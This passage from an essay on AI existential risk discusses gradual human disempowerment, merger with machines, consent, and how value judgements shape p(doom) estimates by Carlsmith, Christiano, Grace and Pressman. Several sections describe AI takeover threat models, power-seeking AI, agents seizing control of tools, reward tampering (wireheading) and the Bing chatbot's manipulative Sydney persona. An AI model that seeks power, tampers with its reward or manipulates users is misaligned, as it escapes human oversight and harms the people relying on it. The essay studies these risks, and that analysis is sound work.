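Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a version of this process that could begin with office software, before uploading is possible, and wouldn't require any AI to seek power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well mainly because they can't run without people. People visibly influence these systems through voting and consumer choice, but they also have influence because the systems need them to work, pay taxes and fight wars. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

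In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Labour's share has been fairly stable for over a century. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so firms make those things. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to more complicated ones. If AI can do the complicated ones too, money will stop flowing mainly to workers.

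Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, which is mild, from absolute disempowerment, which is severe. In the relative case, people still have plenty of money and the economy is booming, but less and less of the economy has anything to do with them. In the absolute case, AI firms outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities while entertainment costs almost nothing. The 2150 minority is in the relative case.

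Culture has also depended on people to carry it, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a popular belief could be. If AI systems write, select and pass on most ideas, an idea could spread widely while doing people serious harm. A small example of AI systems helping to spread an idea began in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. With a few lines of prompting, other companies' models would adopt the same personality, though it did little harm.

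States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this has given rulers a reason to educate people and extend their rights. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them, and taxes on AI companies could put every government in that position. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might obey it. Elections could continue throughout, while politicians ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean.

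If a state tried to fix a bad economy by taxing AI firms and paying everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living just when it no longer relied on them for revenue. A follow-up essay, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, compares relying on one system to fix another to a shell game. States can regulate economies, culture can influence states and economic power can shape culture, so each answer is reasonable on its own. But they all fail if all three systems are becoming less dependent on people at the same time.

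Incremental change would be hard to reverse partly because people who wanted to reverse it would no longer have the means. Workers, for example, would have no leverage in a strike if machines kept doing the work. Firms also stop training people for jobs they expect to automate, so the skills may vanish before the machines are ready. Companies and countries that keep humans in charge will lose business to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight and taxing AI revenue, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs to follow, the more people will gain by getting around it.

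Heavy automation alone isn't enough for an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. Citizens of a country that lets AI run its hospitals are clearly not permanently disempowered if they can still understand the results, sack the minister and change the arrangement. The minority of 2150 probably would be.

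### Whether people would put up with it

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that society in these scenarios slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". The feedback in them always makes things worse, whereas people in real societies also organise, resist and change their minds. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened; for example, a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. He thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could by itself set off a major social conflict, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrives. After that, the trend might reverse, or different countries might go different ways.

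Jedlička's point about conflict is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a steady decline. It's less clear that conflict makes the outcome better, since people can fight and lose. The British monarchy, for example, kept its forms but lost its power. The tax office still collects money in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. This history fits Jedlička's point well, since it took a civil war, one king's execution and another's exile for the monarchy to lose that power.

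People could own the machines, which considerably weakens the argument about the economy. If AI systems invest faithfully for their owners, the economy keeps producing what the owners want and they stay rich, even if nobody works. AI systems that compete fiercely for jobs might also earn only enough to pay for their own computing, leaving them nothing to spend on their own aims.

But it doesn't remove the problem. People who live on investments need a state that protects their property, and if they lose it they have no wages to fall back on. Many people own very little. Kulveit and colleagues cite Britain's landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. A lot depends on whether AI systems serve the individuals who own them. If they do, the more likely danger is that a few owners control everything, which is bad but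 isn't the same as humans losing control.

Human control could also weaken while humans are still doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they have to compete with AI systems working alone. If those teams work faster, but their work reflects values their human members wouldn't otherwise hold, important work could drift away from human values even though every team includes a person. Taking an AI's advice is often harmless, but it becomes a problem if it distorts someone's picture of the world or leads her to judgements that aren't really hers.

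This kind of loss would be hard to spot. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect small decreases in control until they had already given up their authority, and calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment. Without one, it would be hard to tell whether a fall in labour's share of GDP was an early stage of disempowerment or only an economic change.

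### Hanson on values that have always changed

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks people blame AI for changes in values that would happen anyway. Someone from the year 1000 would be appalled by what most Europeans now believe about God, marriage and kings, and our descendants will probably appal us too. Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, attributes some of the fear of AI to prejudice against "a metal mind" and the rest to fear of change, made worse by not knowing what future AIs will be like. Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, describes Hanson's approach as an attempt to fit AI doom into a broader discussion of changing values and fear of the future.

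Hanson expects artificial minds to take over eventually. He sees them as our "deformed and misshapen descendants", as Hanania puts it in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, rather than an alien force that appears overnight. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks AI isn't likely to destroy much more value than other future scenarios would.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes one such future in detail. An "em" is an emulated, or uploaded, human. Ems run an economy so fast that people with ordinary brains can't compete in it. Competition fills this economy with copies of a few exceptionally productive individuals, and most copies last only a short time. This sounds much like Bostrom's world of drudgery, but Hanson's ems still have friends, love affairs and pride in their work, and he doesn't regard their world as worthless.

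History partly supports him. Nobody decided that humanity should take up farming, or that states, slavery and epidemics should follow from it. If losing control of where civilisation is heading counts as doom, then either doom happened thousands of years ago or humans never had that control.

But the farmers had the same emotions as the hunters before them. They loved their children, got bored and needed each other's help, and this kept their values within a certain range. Uploads could edit those emotions, and AI systems might never have had them. Past drift also did harm, including to people born into slavery.

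Hanson has become more worried about drift. Kulveit and colleagues summarise his recent argument that societies have lost much of the feedback that used to favour customs good for human welfare, so culture could drift into catastrophe, though not necessarily an existential one. He warns in *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, an interview with Faggella for The Trajectory, that humanity is losing the adaptive capacities that once made civilisations robust. Hanson now fears what too little competition could do, unlike Bostrom, who fears that too much will destroy what people value.

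To show that AI deserves no special fear, Hanson needs to establish that artificial descendants would differ from us about as much as distant human descendants would. He also needs to establish that such a large difference would be acceptable before he can conclude that we can relax. Someone who believes only the first claim could just as well start worrying about both kinds of descendants. One reply, in *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk*, is that humanity should understand value drift thoroughly before allowing much of it. Humanity has perhaps a billion years ahead, so it would lose little by waiting more than ten years, and the choice may not be available later. The writer admits that the waiting could go on forever and stifle the future.

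### Yudkowsky on how much one loss can cost

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, takes a much gloomier view of drift in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human values reliably and in detail, because people value many separate things and losing just one of them might ruin everything.

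One of Yudkowsky's examples is boredom. A civilisation with every human value except the desire for variety might find the single best experience available and replay it for ever. In another example, a civilisation makes brilliant discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. He says that more than one possible loss would be this bad, but not that all of them would.

The claim is easier to assess with some simple arithmetic. Suppose human values have ten components, and we score a future from 0 to 1 on each. We could combine the scores by averaging them or by multiplying them:

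| Future | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Nine components intact, one lost completely | 0.90 | 0 |
| All ten at 90% | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| All ten at 99% | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If averaging is right, a future can lose quite a lot and still be good, but if multiplying is right, even small losses in every component do serious damage. Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile needs something like multiplication for at least a few components. His case is strong for consciousness, since most people would see little point in a universe that nobody experienced, but much weaker for boredom. Somebody who thinks that only pleasure matters would be delighted by a civilisation that repeated its best moment for ever, and even a person who found it depressing might not call it worthless.

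Yudkowsky also needs to show that our likely successors would lose one of these crucial components. Competition might protect some of them. A mind that never got bored with its old methods would learn little and fall behind rivals that kept looking for better ones. He answers that a mind can explore without being bored. A gambler facing a row of slot machines should try them all until he knows which pays best, then play only that one. This works if the payouts never change, but a mind with rivals would have to keep checking for better options.

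Yudkowsky was also writing long before companies trained AI systems on huge amounts of human text. Barnett thinks that because of this training, even unaligned AIs might not be especially alien.

If Yudkowsky is right, a slow transition isn't safer just because each step is small. Suppose uploads who do repetitive work start paying to reduce their boredom. They feel better and earn more, and after a few generations nobody gets bored. A small, popular change would then have removed something essential, and the people who had lost it would be the least likely to notice.

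### Carlsmith's question about other humans

In his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why, if an AI with slightly wrong values would make the future worthless, a human with slightly different values wouldn't do the same. Your neighbour doesn't want exactly what you want. Given enough power and time to pursue his own ideal as far as it would go, he might create a universe that seemed to you as empty as one full of paperclips, and so might your great-grandchildren.

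Yudkowsky can answer that humans share most of their psychology and would largely agree if they knew more and thought for longer. He may be right, but people who have spent their lives on moral philosophy still disagree about a great deal. Without an answer like this, a person who believes that value is fragile has reason to distrust everyone else and to want to control the future herself. Carlsmith is uneasy about where that leads, since many tyrants have felt the same way.

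Carlsmith also disputes Hanson's charge that it is prejudiced to fear future AIs more than future humans. People fear AIs more because they think AIs are more likely to kill and steal, and more likely to have values that would leave the future worthless. Hanson thinks they are wrong on both counts, and infers that the extra fear is a bias towards their own group. Carlsmith replies that the charge depends on whether they are in fact wrong, since fearing AIs more isn't prejudiced if AIs really are more dangerous.

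Carlsmith thinks that even if Hanson is right, and ordinary human values would drift until our descendants made a world worthless by our standards, it would be strange to conclude that we should stop worrying about AI. Anyone who cared about the future would also have a reason to steer human values. Parents already do this when they teach their children to be kind. But fixing the values of every later generation would go much further, and most of us are glad the Victorians didn't do it.

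Dividing power might make this less alarming. If a hundred groups with different values each control 1% of the future's resources, and you agree with only one of them, you get 1% of what you wanted even if the other 99 produce nothing you care about. Someone who dislikes gambling would much prefer that to a 1% chance of getting everything and a 99% chance of getting nothing. Dividing power also gives the other groups much less reason to fight you. The arrangement works for both humans and AIs as long as the groups keep to it, but Bostrom's scenarios are a reason to doubt that they would do so forever.

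Anyone who argues from fragility that AI successors would be doom but human descendants would be fine therefore needs to say what the humans have that the AIs lack. Shared emotions are the most plausible candidate, but uploads could edit these, so a merged population might start with the advantage and then lose it.

### Whether merging would keep humans in the race

The chess teams that Alexander described are the usual evidence against the idea that people could compete with machines by becoming partly machine. The grandmasters were useful partners for about ten years and then added nothing. Alexander argues in *Should The Future Be Human?* that connecting a brain to a computer doesn't help much by itself. With a calculator in your head, you could add seven and five by thinking about it, but that's hardly better than holding the calculator in your hand. He expects that in the very distant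 future a few eccentric rich people might try to merge, after AIs have solved the technical problems.

The slowest part of a system limits the speed of the whole. Suppose a merged person does 90% of a task on hardware that is a thousand times faster than a brain, and the other 10% in her original neurons. She is about ten times as fast as an ordinary person, but a machine working alone is a thousand times as fast. If she cuts the brain's part to 1%, she becomes about 91 times as fast as an ordinary person, which is still much slower than the machine. She can catch up only by reducing the brain's part to almost nothing, and by then it's hard to say in what sense a human has merged with a machine.

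She is then back in Bostrom's first scenario, handing over one function after another because each is slow. Uploading would remove the slow tissue, but uploads would still have to compete with each other and with AI systems that never had to resemble a person. Hanson's ems do well because he assumes that emulation arrives before AI of comparable ability, but so far AI has advanced much faster.

If people want a human judge, one who takes a week to reach a verdict may be better than a machine that takes a second. Voters could pass laws that reserve certain decisions for humans or for minds descended from them, and frightened voters might well do so. A merged official would at least understand more of what the machines were doing than an ordinary one. Merger could therefore help people supervise AI in a society that had already decided to keep humans in charge, but it looks much less promising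 as a way to win an open competition.

### What consent would require

A person's consent to an operation normally counts if she understands it, is capable of deciding, and could reasonably refuse. Merger is hard to understand because philosophers disagree so much about whether the person who wakes up afterwards would be the same person. Refusing could be even harder if everyone else agrees to merge.

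Suppose a hundred translators each earn £50,000 a year, and a chip that costs £5,000 a year would let any of them do twice the work. The first to get one earns far more than before, and the others have to follow or lose their customers. Once they all have chips, competition brings prices down until each of them earns £50,000 again, before paying for the chip. Customers are better off, but every translator is £5,000 a year poorer and has a device in her head. They might all have voted to ban the chip, even though getting one was the best choice open to each of them at the time.

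So a hundred individual decisions to accept a chip don't amount to a collective decision to live in a world of chips. A vote would come closer, but it would also bind translators who wanted chips anyway, and it wouldn't affect translators abroad. Bostrom calls for a single world authority to address the same problem on a much larger scale.

Refusal would be a real option only if people who refused had an income, medical care, and courts and elections they could follow with an ordinary brain. The Amish refuse many modern technologies and live reasonably well in the United States because their neighbours leave them alone and the state protects their land, but they have very little influence over the country. A minority in 2150 could live on the same terms, and some would be content. Others would feel that they had never agreed to give up their influence in exchange for keeping an ordinary brain.

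Later generations can't be asked at all. Parents make large decisions for their children, including what language they speak and what religion they grow up in, and we accept this partly because the children can later change their minds. That reason wouldn't apply if a parent altered a child so that she would never want to change her mind.

This also makes the approval of later generations hard to interpret. If a company designed workers to love dull work, the workers would sincerely say they were happy with it. Their contentment could just mean that the design had worked, though if they complained, we should take that very seriously.

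A generation that can't ask its descendants for permission could at least leave them a way to reverse the transition. It could keep some people trained to do the work that machines had taken over and pass laws that let those people take back that work. Both would cost money every year, and a country that paid for them would fall a little behind one that didn't.

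## How the value judgement enters an estimate of doom

An irreversible change might lead to a good society, so whether it adds to someone's p(doom) depends on a value judgement. A few people have published enough detail to separate that judgement from their forecasts, which lets us keep each forecast fixed, change the judgement and see how much p(doom) changes.

### Two formulas

The two readers of the 2150 story were each certain whether it was doom. Many people would be less sure, perhaps because they can't decide whether uploads are conscious. To allow for that doubt, give each possible outcome *i* a probability pᵢ, and let dᵢ be someone's credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) that the outcome counts as doom. Then

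p(doom) = Σ pᵢ × dᵢ

where Σ means that we do the multiplication for every outcome and add up the results. The outcomes mustn't overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. Someone with a firm classification rule sets every d to 0 or 1, so for her the formula just adds up the probabilities of the outcomes she counts.

One drawback of p(doom) is that it treats everything it counts as equally bad. If a disappointing society of uploads and a dead planet both count as doom, and they are equally likely, they add the same amount to the total. The expected loss of value takes account of how bad each outcome is:

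expected loss = Σ pᵢ × (1 − vᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the share of achievable value that outcome *i* would contain. The best achievable future has a v of 1 and a worthless one has 0. A future of mass torture would be worse than nothing, so its v would be negative and its loss would exceed 100%.

The two formulas give the same answer for someone who is certain that every future is either perfect or worthless, and who counts only the worthless ones as doom. They give different answers for anyone who thinks some futures are partly good. For example, someone who is sure that a society of uploads would be 70% as good as the best human future could reasonably say that it isn't doom, which makes d zero, and still expect to lose 30% of the value if it happens.

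"Achievable" is hard to define. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, discusses the problem in a note on Ord's definition of existential catastrophe. If we measure humanity's loss by the best future still open to it, humanity may have lost nothing under a permanent dictatorship, because the dictator could always choose to free everyone, even though he never will. If we measure the loss by the drop in the future's expected value, learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought could count as an existential catastrophe. The calculations below use the best future that people could realistically reach from today as the standard, and it stays fixed whatever happens later.

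### An invented example

The probabilities and values in this table are invented and are not anyone's forecast. "Replacement through competition" means that machines or heavily altered minds gradually take over without violence because they do everything more cheaply.

| Outcome | Probability | Share of value | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in control | 40% | 1 | 0 points |
| Voluntary merger | 20% | 0.9 | 2 points |
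| Replacement through competition | 20% | 0.5 | 10 points |
| Violent replacement by human-like minds | 10% | 0.3 | 7 points |
| Extinction with nothing of value after it | 10% | 0 | 10 points |
| Total | 100% | | 29% |

Four people could accept all these probabilities and still give very different answers when someone asks for their p(doom):

- 60%, if anything other than human control is doom;
- 40%, if voluntary merger is acceptable;
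- 20%, if peaceful replacement is acceptable too;
- 10%, if any successor with a valuable future is acceptable, however it came to power.

The person who puts the chance of doom at 60% may believe that we are our biological brains and die when chips replace them. A strict total utilitarian might put it at 10%.

Someone who hasn't settled on a rule can set each d to her credence that the outcome is doom. Suppose her credences are 0.2 for voluntary merger, 0.5 for replacement through competition, 0.9 for violent replacement by human-like minds and 1 for valueless extinction. Multiplying each outcome's probability by its d and adding the results gives a p(doom) of 4 + 10 + 9 + 10 = 33%, which differs from the figure under any of the four rules.

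Replacement through competition contributes as much to the 29% expected loss as valueless extinction does, because it is twice as likely and half as bad. The person whose p(doom) is 20% excludes replacement, although it accounts for about a third of the expected loss under these values.

A rule with a cut-off can also make p(doom) jump. If an existential catastrophe has to destroy more than half of the future's potential value, the table gives a 20% chance of one, because replacement through competition loses exactly half and so doesn't count. Suppose somebody reconsiders that future and lowers its value from 0.5 to 0.49. Her estimated chance of an existential catastrophe doubles to 40%, but her expected loss rises only from 29% to 29.2%. A 20-point change in someone's p(doom) may therefore come only from reclassifying a borderline case.

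The values in the table also assume that a future under human control is the best possible one. Shiller would disagree, since he thinks carefully designed artificial minds could have much better lives than ours. If a human future is only half as good as the best future such minds could have, its share of value falls from 1 to 0.5. With nothing else changed, the expected loss rises to 49%, and 20 points of that come from futures in which humans stay in control. So someone who welcomes successors could expect a larger loss than someone who fears them, though she would expect it to come about differently.

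### How far a new rule can move the total

Switching from one classification rule to another can change p(doom) by at most the combined probability of the outcomes that the two rules classify differently. In the invented example, people might disagree about whether merger, replacement through competition and violent replacement by human-like minds count as doom. The combined probability of these outcomes is 50%, which equals the gap between the highest and lowest estimates of p(doom).

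The gap is much smaller for someone who expects valueless extinction. A pessimist might give that outcome 90%, human control 5%, and the three disputed outcomes 5% between them. Her p(doom) would then be 95% on the strictest rule and 90% on the most lenient. Changing her mind completely about merger would move it by at most five percentage points.

An optimist might give human control 90%, the disputed outcomes 9% and valueless extinction 1%. His p(doom) is then 10% if all the disputed outcomes count as doom and 1% if none do. That range is not much wider than the pessimist's in percentage points, but his highest estimate is ten times his lowest. It is therefore especially useful to ask what people count as doom when they put their p(doom) at only a few per cent.

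Real estimates also differ in how much they depend on disputable judgements about what counts as doom. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reportedly told the podcast Doom Debates that his p(doom) was about 12% and that he gave at least 9% to extinction by 2050. Extinction therefore makes up at least three-quarters of his p(doom). If nothing valuable followed extinction, then judging every future with humans in it to be good would lower his p(doom) by no more than 3 points. A critic who thought extinction's share was far too high put his own p(doom) at 60% and his chance of extinction by 2050 at only 10%. The other 50 points could include later extinction, so we can't assume they are all open to dispute, but his estimate clearly leaves much more room for argument about what counts as doom.

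This limit on the shift depends on an earlier value judgement about which outcomes are worthless. The last row of the invented table describes extinction with "nothing of value after it". Two people could picture the same AI spreading across the galaxy, and one could put it in that row while the other put it under human-like successors. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile will put most AI takeovers in the last row. The pessimist's estimate may seem unaffected by arguments about value only because she already used one to put 90% of the probability there.

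### Christiano's separate estimates

Christiano's 2023 estimates are the easiest to break down because he had stopped giving a single number. He gave a 22% chance that AI takes over, with 15% from systems that humans build and 7% from later systems that those AIs build. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, by which he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. Takeovers account for 11 points of that 20%, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, account for 9. His highest figure was 46%, for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within the same ten years.

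The 46% consists of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without a takeover, and another 15% for messing up in other ways. His examples of other ways were driving ourselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments. If we treat the takeover deaths as falling within his ten years, we can split his forecast into outcomes that don't overlap:

| Outcome | Probability |
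|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most humans don't die | 11% |
| Most humans die without a takeover | 9% |
| Humanity messes up its future in another way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

Which rows count as doom depends on the definition. Counting only futures in which most humans die gives 20%, and counting only takeovers gives 22%. The totals are close, but only 11 points of each come from the same futures. Counting futures with either or both gives 31%, and adding the other ways of messing up the future gives Christiano's 46%.

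Christiano's 46% includes every takeover, even those that most people survive. Someone who thought all of those survivable takeovers would lead to good futures could subtract 11 points and arrive at 35%. Approving of everything in the 15% row as well would lower the estimate to 20%, but that would be hard to defend, because the row includes permanent dystopia, which is bad on nearly any view, and a society that has driven itself crazy, which seems almost as bad. Reasonable people are most likely to disagree about "unwise commitments", since some could regard a commitment to merge with machines as the best decision in history. Christiano didn't divide up the 15%, so we can't say how many of its points are open to dispute.

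The half of the takeovers that most humans survive isn't clearly good either. Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half, so billions could die in a future that the table puts in the second row. One reader also pointed out that the ten-year limit leaves out anyone the AI kills later.

Another reader objected that a future needn't be either good or irreversibly messed up. He imagined an immortal dictator ruling the world for a thousand years, after which humanity gets another chance at a good future. Because the damage isn't permanent, this wouldn't count as doom on Christiano's definition. It would also hardly affect the expected loss, since a thousand years is only a millionth of a billion-year future, though the people living under the dictator wouldn't think the loss trivial. Both formulas are designed to judge the very long run, so they can give almost no weight to things that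 people alive today have good reason to fear.

Christiano asked readers to treat all these figures as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Such swings are bigger than the 11 points that depend on whether a takeover with survivors is acceptable. The subtraction is still useful because, however likely he thinks takeover is on a given day, about half of that probability is for outcomes that someone could in principle welcome.

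### Carlsmith's sixth factor

Carlsmith made the value judgement a separate step. He considered whether AI systems might permanently take power from humans by 2070, and gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what they could do with power: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
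3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some systems in use do seek power like this, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
5. The problem grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the first five probabilities gives a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment, and the sixth lowers this to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. In the formula, this is one outcome with a p of 5.4% and a d of 0.95. Someone who thought disempowerment had a 50% chance of being a catastrophe would get 2.7%, and someone who put that chance at 10% would get about 0.5%.

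In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If we take it as exactly 10% and keep the sixth and last step at 95%, the implied chance of disempowerment rises to about 10.5%. Putting the sixth step at 50% instead would bring the overall estimate down to about 5.3%. So someone who doubted that step could accept everything else that had made Carlsmith more worried and still end up close to his original estimate.

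Carlsmith says he hasn't thought about the 95% very much, but he considers some reasons for a lower figure. One is that all very intelligent minds might come to want the same things because those things are objectively right. He doubts this, because if someone programs an AI to try to lose at chess, making it cleverer won't lead it to see that it ought to win. He finds it harder to assess whether intelligent agents might converge on cooperative aims because cooperation benefits them, but he thinks it unwise to rely on this when the AIs are much more powerful than we are. He also mentions, without exploring the idea, that people could be optimistic because they expect the AIs to be conscious, to enjoy themselves, to get what they want or to share some of our values. Barnett's argument would fit here.

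The sixth step concerns only disempowerment that humans didn't intend, so a voluntary merger doesn't enter Carlsmith's calculation. He thinks that sharing power with AIs may turn out to be the right path, especially if they are conscious and cooperative, but he wants humanity to choose it knowingly rather than have it forced on us. Someone who reads Parfit and decides that people survive uploading might become enthusiastic about merging, but she would have no reason to change the 95% unless she was also optimistic about AIs that had taken power against our wishes.

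How he treats choice also affects how we should list outcomes. Two worlds could have the same inhabitants in 2150 and differ only in whether people agreed to the change. Anyone who thinks this difference matters needs to list the worlds in separate rows, because a single row for "AIs in charge" would give both the same d.

For most readers, the sixth factor, the value judgement, matters less than the other five. When Carlsmith tried low and high guesses for his steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Moving the sixth factor from 95% to 50% only roughly halves the total. It becomes the largest source of disagreement only for people who are fairly confident that a future under power-seeking AIs would be good.

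The value judgement is also easy to hide. In an appendix, Carlsmith compresses the argument into three steps and gives them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. The last step is now that badly aligned systems "disempower humans at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe". This combines a forecast about who ends up with power and a judgement about whether that would be terrible. A reader who accepted the forecast but not the judgement could only change the 20%, and nobody could tell from her new number why she had changed it.

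### Different ways to reject the last step

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) restates Carlsmith's argument and lists several grounds people might have for denying that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. These grounds apply to different outcomes, so they shouldn't all lower a person's p(doom) by the same amount.

One ground for lowering d is that our posthuman replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are. This applies only to futures that contain such replacements, so in the invented example it could lower d for the merger and replacement rows but not for the last row, where no such beings exist.

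Another view is that adding happy people doesn't make the world better. If so, the loss of future generations might not count as a loss at all, whether we are replaced by angels or by nothing of value. The deaths of people alive at the time would still matter, so a massacre would hardly be acceptable, but it might not count as a catastrophe for the long-term future. As Frick shows, though, someone can doubt that adding happy people makes the world better and still think that humanity's survival matters for its own sake.

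A third ground is that our descendants might suffer. If their lives were bad enough, the v of a future under human control would be negative, and extinction that left nothing of value would be better. Few people who argue about p(doom) hold this view, but both formulas could accommodate it.

Thorstad himself objects to the forecast. People who worry about AI often infer that AIs will seek power because it would help them achieve many goals. Thorstad answers that money would help him achieve many goals too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support Carlsmith's conclusion, someone would have to show that AIs are likely to want power so much that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments don't show this.

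Suppose one reader halves Carlsmith's fourth factor, and another, persuaded by an admirer of posthumans, halves the sixth. Both now have a p(doom) of about 2.6%. The first reader thinks AIs are less likely to seize power than Carlsmith does, while the second accepts his estimate of that risk but thinks a takeover is less likely to be a catastrophe. If they publish only their p(doom), they will appear to agree.

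### Grace's share of bad goals

Not every estimate leaves the value judgement until the end. In a talk in 2023, the AI researcher Katja Grace asked how much of the thinking done by AI systems would go towards bad futures. She treated thinking as a resource, like petrol, which somebody can use for whatever they want. Her rough guesses were:

- 28% of AI thinking happens in agents, meaning systems that pursue goals, and the rest happens in tools.
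- Agents get to use half of their own thinking for their own goals.
- They also gain control of 20% of the thinking done by tools.
- Half of the agents' goals are bad.

Agents then direct 14% of all AI thinking through their own work (half of 28%) and another 14.4% through tools (a fifth of 72%). Half of that combined 28.4% goes towards bad goals, which is about 14% of all AI thinking and matches her figure.

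The value judgement is in the last guess. Grace counted a goal as bad if an agent wanted the long-term future to be bad by our standards, or if it wanted all the resources for something else, so that humans couldn't use them as they had hoped. The goals of a civilisation of happy AIs that took everything for themselves could count as bad under this definition. Someone with a more impartial view might say that only a quarter of the goals were bad, which would cut the share of thinking to about 7%. Someone stricter might say 80%, which would raise it to about 23%.

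Grace was less strict than some because she doubted that an AI's values have to match ours exactly. She said her own values are vague and she would probably be quite happy with a long-term future that another human had chosen. She also showed her audience an AI-generated human face. A face made from a written description that forgot the nose would look terrible, but systems that learn from examples don't seem to make that sort of mistake, so they might learn human values more accurately than she could write them down. This is some reason to expect fewer bad goals, although an AI can learn what people value without pursuing it.

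Grace estimated p(doom) with a fuller model than the one behind the 14%, letting her guesses vary from world to world. In this model, more thinking went toward bad goals than toward good futures in 27% of worlds. She adjusted this down to about 18%, partly because agents with different bad goals would get in each other's way, and partly because humans might still own most of the money and property. Halving the share of bad goals would lower the 27% but wouldn't simply halve it, because the result depends on how her guesses vary as well as on their averages. So the value judgement affects her final number, but its effect is harder to isolate than in Carlsmith's estimate.

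### Pressman's successor traits

In *Varieties of Doom* (2025), the AI developer John David Pressman tries to estimate how likely it is that AI successors would be worth having. He used to tell people privately that his p(doom) was 12%, but he decided not to give a figure in public until he had explained what he thought "doom" covered. He distinguishes seven meanings, ranging from the feeling that machines have made us pointless, through failing to reach a hoped-for utopia, to AIs that torture people. Two of the meanings in between are being wiped out by a successor species and being wiped out by a "paperclipper", an AI that turns everything into something meaningless. He thinks the first would be much less bad.

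To see which is more likely, he starts from Yudkowsky's remark that a good future would contain conscious beings who care about each other and are having fun. He turns this into six traits and guesses the chance that AI successors would have each one:

| Trait | Chance | Pressman's reasoning, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| They are conscious | 80% | Language models can show signs of self-awareness, though it is unclear whether they feel anything |
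| There is more than one of them | 90% | Distances in space would split even a single AI into separate minds |
| They care about each other | 99% | Minds that like having fun will want to have it together |
| They get bored | 90% | A working agent needs something to stop it repeating itself |
| They avoid wireheading | 80% | Developers have to solve this early to get useful agents |
| They keep seeking out new things to learn | 90% | Successful agents so far tend to do this |

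Wireheading means getting a reward directly instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage, as a person does with heroin. An AI might do this by breaking into its own reward counter and setting it to the maximum. Pressman argues that an agent that cheats itself on small tasks will fail at long ones, so developers can't make good general agents without dealing with wireheading.

He multiplies the six numbers and gets 0.46. Since he hasn't listed everything that matters, he cuts this to one third. He also considered whether successors would feel that they had a will of their own, and gave that 50%, but he left it out because he doesn't think a good future requires it. Someone who thinks it is required would get 0.23 before making any further cut.

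Pressman then estimates the chance of a paperclipper by multiplying the chances that each trait is missing, which gives 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million. He admits that this seems a little extreme and says his earlier estimate was under 1%, but he still calls the chance negligible.

A 46% chance of all six traits and a 0.00004% chance of none leave about 54% for successors with only some of them. These successors might be conscious and sociable but addicted to their own reward counters, or curious and hard-working but not conscious. Pressman's 0.00004% is the chance of a worthless future only if any one of the six traits is enough to give a future some value. By that standard, a future of unconscious machines would have some value if the machines never repeated themselves.

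If all six traits are necessary, the chance of a worthless future is 54%, because losing one trait is as bad as losing all of them. This is more than a million times Pressman's figure, though both use the same six guesses. If the traits instead contribute equally and separately to value, we should average the chances of keeping each one, which gives an expected value of about 88% of a future with all six. The truth is probably in between. For example, if consciousness is essential and boredom isn't, the chance of a worthless future is at least 20%, which is Pressman's own estimate of the chance that successors aren't conscious.

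His multiplication also treats the traits as independent, but they aren't. A single mind has nobody else to care about, so those two traits would be missing together. Allowing for this raises the chance of having none of the traits a hundredfold, to 0.004%. Boredom and active learning are also closely connected, since Pressman suggests that boredom may partly be a push to explore when learning slows down. The AI's design could also affect several traits at once. He expects a system to be less conscious the more it relies on searching through possible plans, and such a system might differ from us in other ways too.

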